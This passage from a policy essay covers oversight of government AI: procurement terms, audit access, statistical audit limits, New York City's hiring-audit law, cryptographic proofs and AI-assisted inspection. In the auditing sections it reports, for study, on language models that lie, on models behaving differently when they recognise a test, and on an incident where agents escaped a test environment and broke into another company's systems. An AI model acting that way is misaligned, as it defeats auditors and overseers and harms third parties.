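A supplier can undermine any of these procedures by refusing access or making it too expensive to leave. Caputo would require contracts to include audit rights, access to data and the ability to move to another supplier. Courts could examine trade secrets under an order that keeps them confidential. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights. Governments might have to build their own systems for core functions.

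An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, so these terms belong in the first contract. Small agencies have little power even then, so a standard government-wide clause would help them. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued an AI clause in autumn 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

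### Exemptions for security agencies

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its required practices. The EU AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions include some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The department has a policy on responsible AI, but GAO found problems with staffing and coordination. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases, respondents said no requirement matched the department's principles for responsible AI. In three, they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the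 outputs. Ten cases cannot represent all 378, but they show that individual projects may not apply a department's internal policy.

A public vote on a classified system would often defeat the system's purpose. A closed legislative committee could review it instead, but the law may prevent this. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined whether six such oversight bodies, including those in Britain, the United States and Germany, could lawfully receive a report within 72 hours of a government authorising a cyberattack by an autonomous system. At most one could, often because the law that gave a committee access to secrets excluded current operations. They propose changing those laws and letting committees question the technical reviewers in private, since consistent false testimony is much harder to produce than a false written summary.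 Nobody has yet tested that idea in this setting.

### When a good system has to wait

Delaying approval can also do harm. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women when they worked with AI. In a similar programme that screened 100,000 women a year, radiologists would find about 140 fewer cancers if they had to wait a year for approval to use AI.

Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. This is a good answer for the fraud model, since the agency could hire investigators or fix its contribution records, but a weak one for breast screening, where screening without AI finds fewer cancers. Hospitals know this only because researchers ran a trial, though, and Green wants that kind of evidence before adoption.

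An agency can shorten the wait by running a pilot. OMB's M-25-21 exempts pilots from the required practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, the people involved can opt out. The benefits agency could score 5,000 new claims without delaying any payments, have investigators check the flagged claims and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and compare the results. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could keep labeling a system a pilot for years. A fixed end date, after which the agency must either seek full approval or switch the system off, would prevent this.

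## Independent audits, technical proof and AI-assisted oversight

Even in a well-run pilot, the agency or its supplier chooses the test cases and counts the errors. In an audit, someone else does that job and examines the system against stated criteria. How much an auditor can find depends largely on what the agency and the supplier let them see.

### What auditors learn from different kinds of access

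*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit claims to the fraud model and see the scores, which is enough to test the same file with and without the sick leave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) considers black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the outputs show how the actual system behaves. But auditors find only the faults that their test cases trigger, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct those outputs without fixing the underlying fault.

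White-box access covers the model's parameters and internal calculations, and grey-box access covers some of them. With such access, an auditor can calculate which small change to a file would move the score most, instead of guessing. Interpretability tools can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to users' politics. If nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, it probably can't tailor its answers in this way. An auditor could similarly check whether the fraud model distinguishes claimants by place of birth, although a better tool might find what the first one missed.

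Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to records such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. Suppose investigators used to check sick-leave claims twice as often as others. They would have found more false statements in those claims, and a model trained on their findings would have learned to treat sick leave as suspicious. An auditor with access only to the model could detect this effect but would need the records to find its cause.

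Suppliers object that giving auditors deep access to their systems could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the supplier's premises, sign confidentiality agreements, or test the model's internal workings through a remote interface that does not let them copy the parameters. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into facilities.

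Deep access to a model helps with some audit questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power. The auditors benefited most from more queries and computing power when estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing inside the model helped little, because that gap is a property of the outputs.

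Access mattered much more for detecting a dishonest company. In one task, the company sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no response did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. In another task, auditors had to detect lies by four language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on how reliably they rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access averaged 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's internal layers averaged 0.92.

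The first two tasks used very small models, so the exact results may not hold for large ones. The results still suggest that a law should base an auditor's access on the purpose of the audit. An auditor could look for discrimination in the fraud model from the outside, but could not rule out that the supplier had tampered with the results. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model that does well in an audit may do worse in ordinary use.

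### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 closed claims at random, runs them through the agency's system, and finds no wrongful refusals. If the system wrongly refused a share *p* of all claims, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.1%, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the wrongful refusal rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when an audit finds no wrongful refusals, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of claims tested, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 claims.

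A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 wrongful refusals in 100,000 claims, and they could all fall on one group. If 1% of claimants have worked abroad, the sample contains only about 30 of them. Even if the tests found no failures among those 30, the rate of wrongful refusals for that group could plausibly be as high as about 10%.

The result also holds only for the version the auditor tested and for a similar mix of claims. Suppose 1% of claims come from people who have worked abroad, and the system wrongly refuses 9% of those claims and no others. The overall failure rate is 0.09%, which is within the limit. If these claimants' share of claims rises to 10%, the overall rate rises to 0.9%, even though the system hasn't changed.

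*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse when they no longer hold. The benefits auditor's finding could lapse whenever the supplier retrains the model or the share of any listed group doubles. Running the same 3,000 claims again would take little work, because the auditor already knows the right answers. But the auditor would need new claims if the mix had changed or if the supplier might have tuned the model to the old ones.

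### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to select or score applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often applicants of each sex and ethnic group advance. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although other discrimination laws would apply.

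Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and reach different answers about whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. The US government's "principal basis" test for high-impact systems gives agencies similar discretion over whether a system is covered.

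The published audits also have serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can hide a disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women in that group advanced, the true ratio is about 0.69. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old audit when they posted a new one, so people can compare the two only if someone saved a copy of the old one.

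Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

In December 2025, the New York state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

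The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. These changes should help it catch incomplete audits. The department could also narrow employers' discretion by rewriting its definition of a covered tool, but setting a pass mark would probably require a new law.

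Audits of human oversight could go wrong in a similar way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether reviewers detect errors. The clerk with 30 seconds per file could pass a checklist because she has had training, knows about automation bias and has a button to stop the system. An experiment would probably show that she misses errors, but it costs more and may need repeating after an update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments where the answers are unclear. But the clerk's checklist answers would be clear and still misleading, so at least a small test with planted errors should be compulsory.

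### Proving that a secret rule was followed

An agency may have good reasons to keep a rule secret, for example to stop fraudsters from evading it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to show that an agency applied the same rule to everyone without revealing it. For the benefits agency's scorecard, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before any claims arrive, the agency combines the scorecard with a long random number, runs both through a one-way mathematical function, and publishes the short code that results. This is a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work back from the code to the scorecard, and the agency cannot later produce a different scorecard that matches the code.
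2. For each claim, the agency publishes similar codes for the claimant's data and the result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that the committed scorecard, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. The file reveals none of the three.
4. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software. The warehouse worker also gets the random numbers for her own data and result, so she can confirm that those codes belong to her case.
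5. If she sues, a court can order the agency to disclose the scorecard and check it against the code from step 1.

The random numbers prevent people from guessing the threshold. If the agency made a code from a threshold with two decimal places alone, anyone could try all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

To create the proof, software turns the calculation into a long list of small equations and shows that the agency has numbers that satisfy all of them. This is quick for a scorecard but slow for a large model, which performs billions of multiplications each time it runs. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 claims would take almost three years on one machine.

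The agency could reduce the time spent on proofs by publishing codes for every claim and then proving only a random sample that an auditor chooses after publication. If the agency had departed from the rule in 1% of claims, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those claims, and the proofs would take 75 hours. Newer methods are probably faster, but many current models are much larger. Proofs are harder still for agents, because they run a model many times per case and depend on outside documents and software.

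Where such proofs are practical, they show whether the system that decided a claim is the one regulators approved. If a supplier changed the model without telling anyone, it could no longer produce valid proofs for the approved version. It also could not answer an auditor's query with the response to a different input, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

But the proofs show only that the agency applied its rule consistently, not that the rule or the result is fair. The agency could prove that it consistently applied a scorecard that added two points for every foreign-born claimant. It could also prove that it followed its rule when it refused the worker based on eleven recorded months, even though the record was incomplete. And it could prove that its rule never uses place of birth, but the rule might still use a postcode that closely tracks it.

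An auditor who is allowed to see the rule can rerun stored decisions, which takes far fewer resources than cryptographic proof. Cryptographic proof is therefore most useful when the supplier will not show the system to anyone, or when the public does not trust the auditor. In other cases, better records may be enough. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that AI agents record each claim they make and the source they checked it against, so that an auditor of hiring software would not have to reconstruct every applicant's score from logs.

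### Who should do the auditing

Auditors need independence, access and expertise, but few have all three. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator or AI institute | From companies, but less so from the government | Strong if the law can compel disclosure | Depends on budget and pay |
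| Licensed private verifier | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Strong if the licence requires it | Potentially high |
| Outside researcher | Usually high | Mostly public information and outputs | High but uneven |

State bodies are the natural choice for auditing powerful companies, because a legislature can give them the right to demand documents. Without that right, they rely on cooperation, as Britain's AI Security Institute largely does when it tests companies' models. Public auditors that examine other parts of government can often only recommend changes. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that New York City had only partly carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the city's use of AI.

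When access depends on a company's consent, the company can shape the investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits of leading AI companies.

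*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes requiring each AI company to hire a private regulator licensed by the government. The government would set the required outcome, such as a limit on how many honest claimants a fraud model may delay, and license only regulators that can show their methods achieve it. It would also supervise the regulators and revoke the licences of those that failed. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between regulators to produce better methods than a government agency could develop alone.

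Companies may hire the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways to pay for audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, similar to the American board that oversees financial auditors.

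Some bills would encourage companies to seek certification by reducing their liability. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Its original text gave developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under such a rule, a carelessly issued certificate could leave an injured person without compensation. A safer reward would be easier access to government contracts, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend.

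Outside researchers have the least access but can still find a lot. The students in New York documented the hiring law's problems more than a year before the comptroller did, using only employers' websites. Testing an AI product is riskier, because the company may close a researcher's account or sue over a breach of its terms. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbours" for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Such protection would require few resources, but it would not make a company hand over its training data.

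An unpublished audit report can help a regulator, but claimants and voters cannot use it, no matter who did the audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the EU has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms since 2024, but that audit laws do not always require the reports to be public.

### Using AI to inspect AI

Auditors spend much of their time reading, and AI could reduce that work, as Caputo expects it to do for courts and legislatures. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also analyse documents too sensitive to show to an auditor and report only its conclusions. Gaube and colleagues include such tools in their framework for human oversight, but as support for people who remain responsible for intervening.

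The sceptic can reply that an AI inspector is also opaque and changing, so someone has to inspect it too. A third system added to check the second would need inspection as well.

This regress can stop if checking an answer is easier than finding it. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a small program can check every line if someone writes the proof in a suitable language. Ordinary evidence is sometimes easier to check than to find, too. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The advantage may depend on the models having access to information the judge lacks. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and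 colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and found mixed results when judge and debaters had the same information.

An auditor of a large record is usually in a position like that of Khan's judges. The auditor can read any page that an AI inspector points to, but cannot easily tell how many errors the inspector missed.

The agency can plant faults to estimate how many errors the inspector misses. Suppose it adds 300 faulty files and the inspector finds 285, a catch rate of 95%. If the inspector also finds 950 genuine errors, there were probably about 1,000, so about 50 remain. The agency can make this estimate without understanding how the inspector works, and can repeat the test whenever the inspector changes.

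The estimate is reliable only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. With full access and the most data, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. An inspector that finds every missing payslip could therefore still overlook discrimination. A second inspector helps if it makes different mistakes. If each misses 10% of errors, together they miss only 1% when their misses are unrelated, but up to 10% when they tend to miss the same errors.

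People still have to look for faults that nobody thought to plant. An auditor could give caseworkers 300 files picked at random from those no inspector had flagged, along with the payslips and enough time to read them. If the caseworkers checked carefully and found no errors, the error rate among the unflagged files would probably be below 1%, regardless of how the inspectors work.
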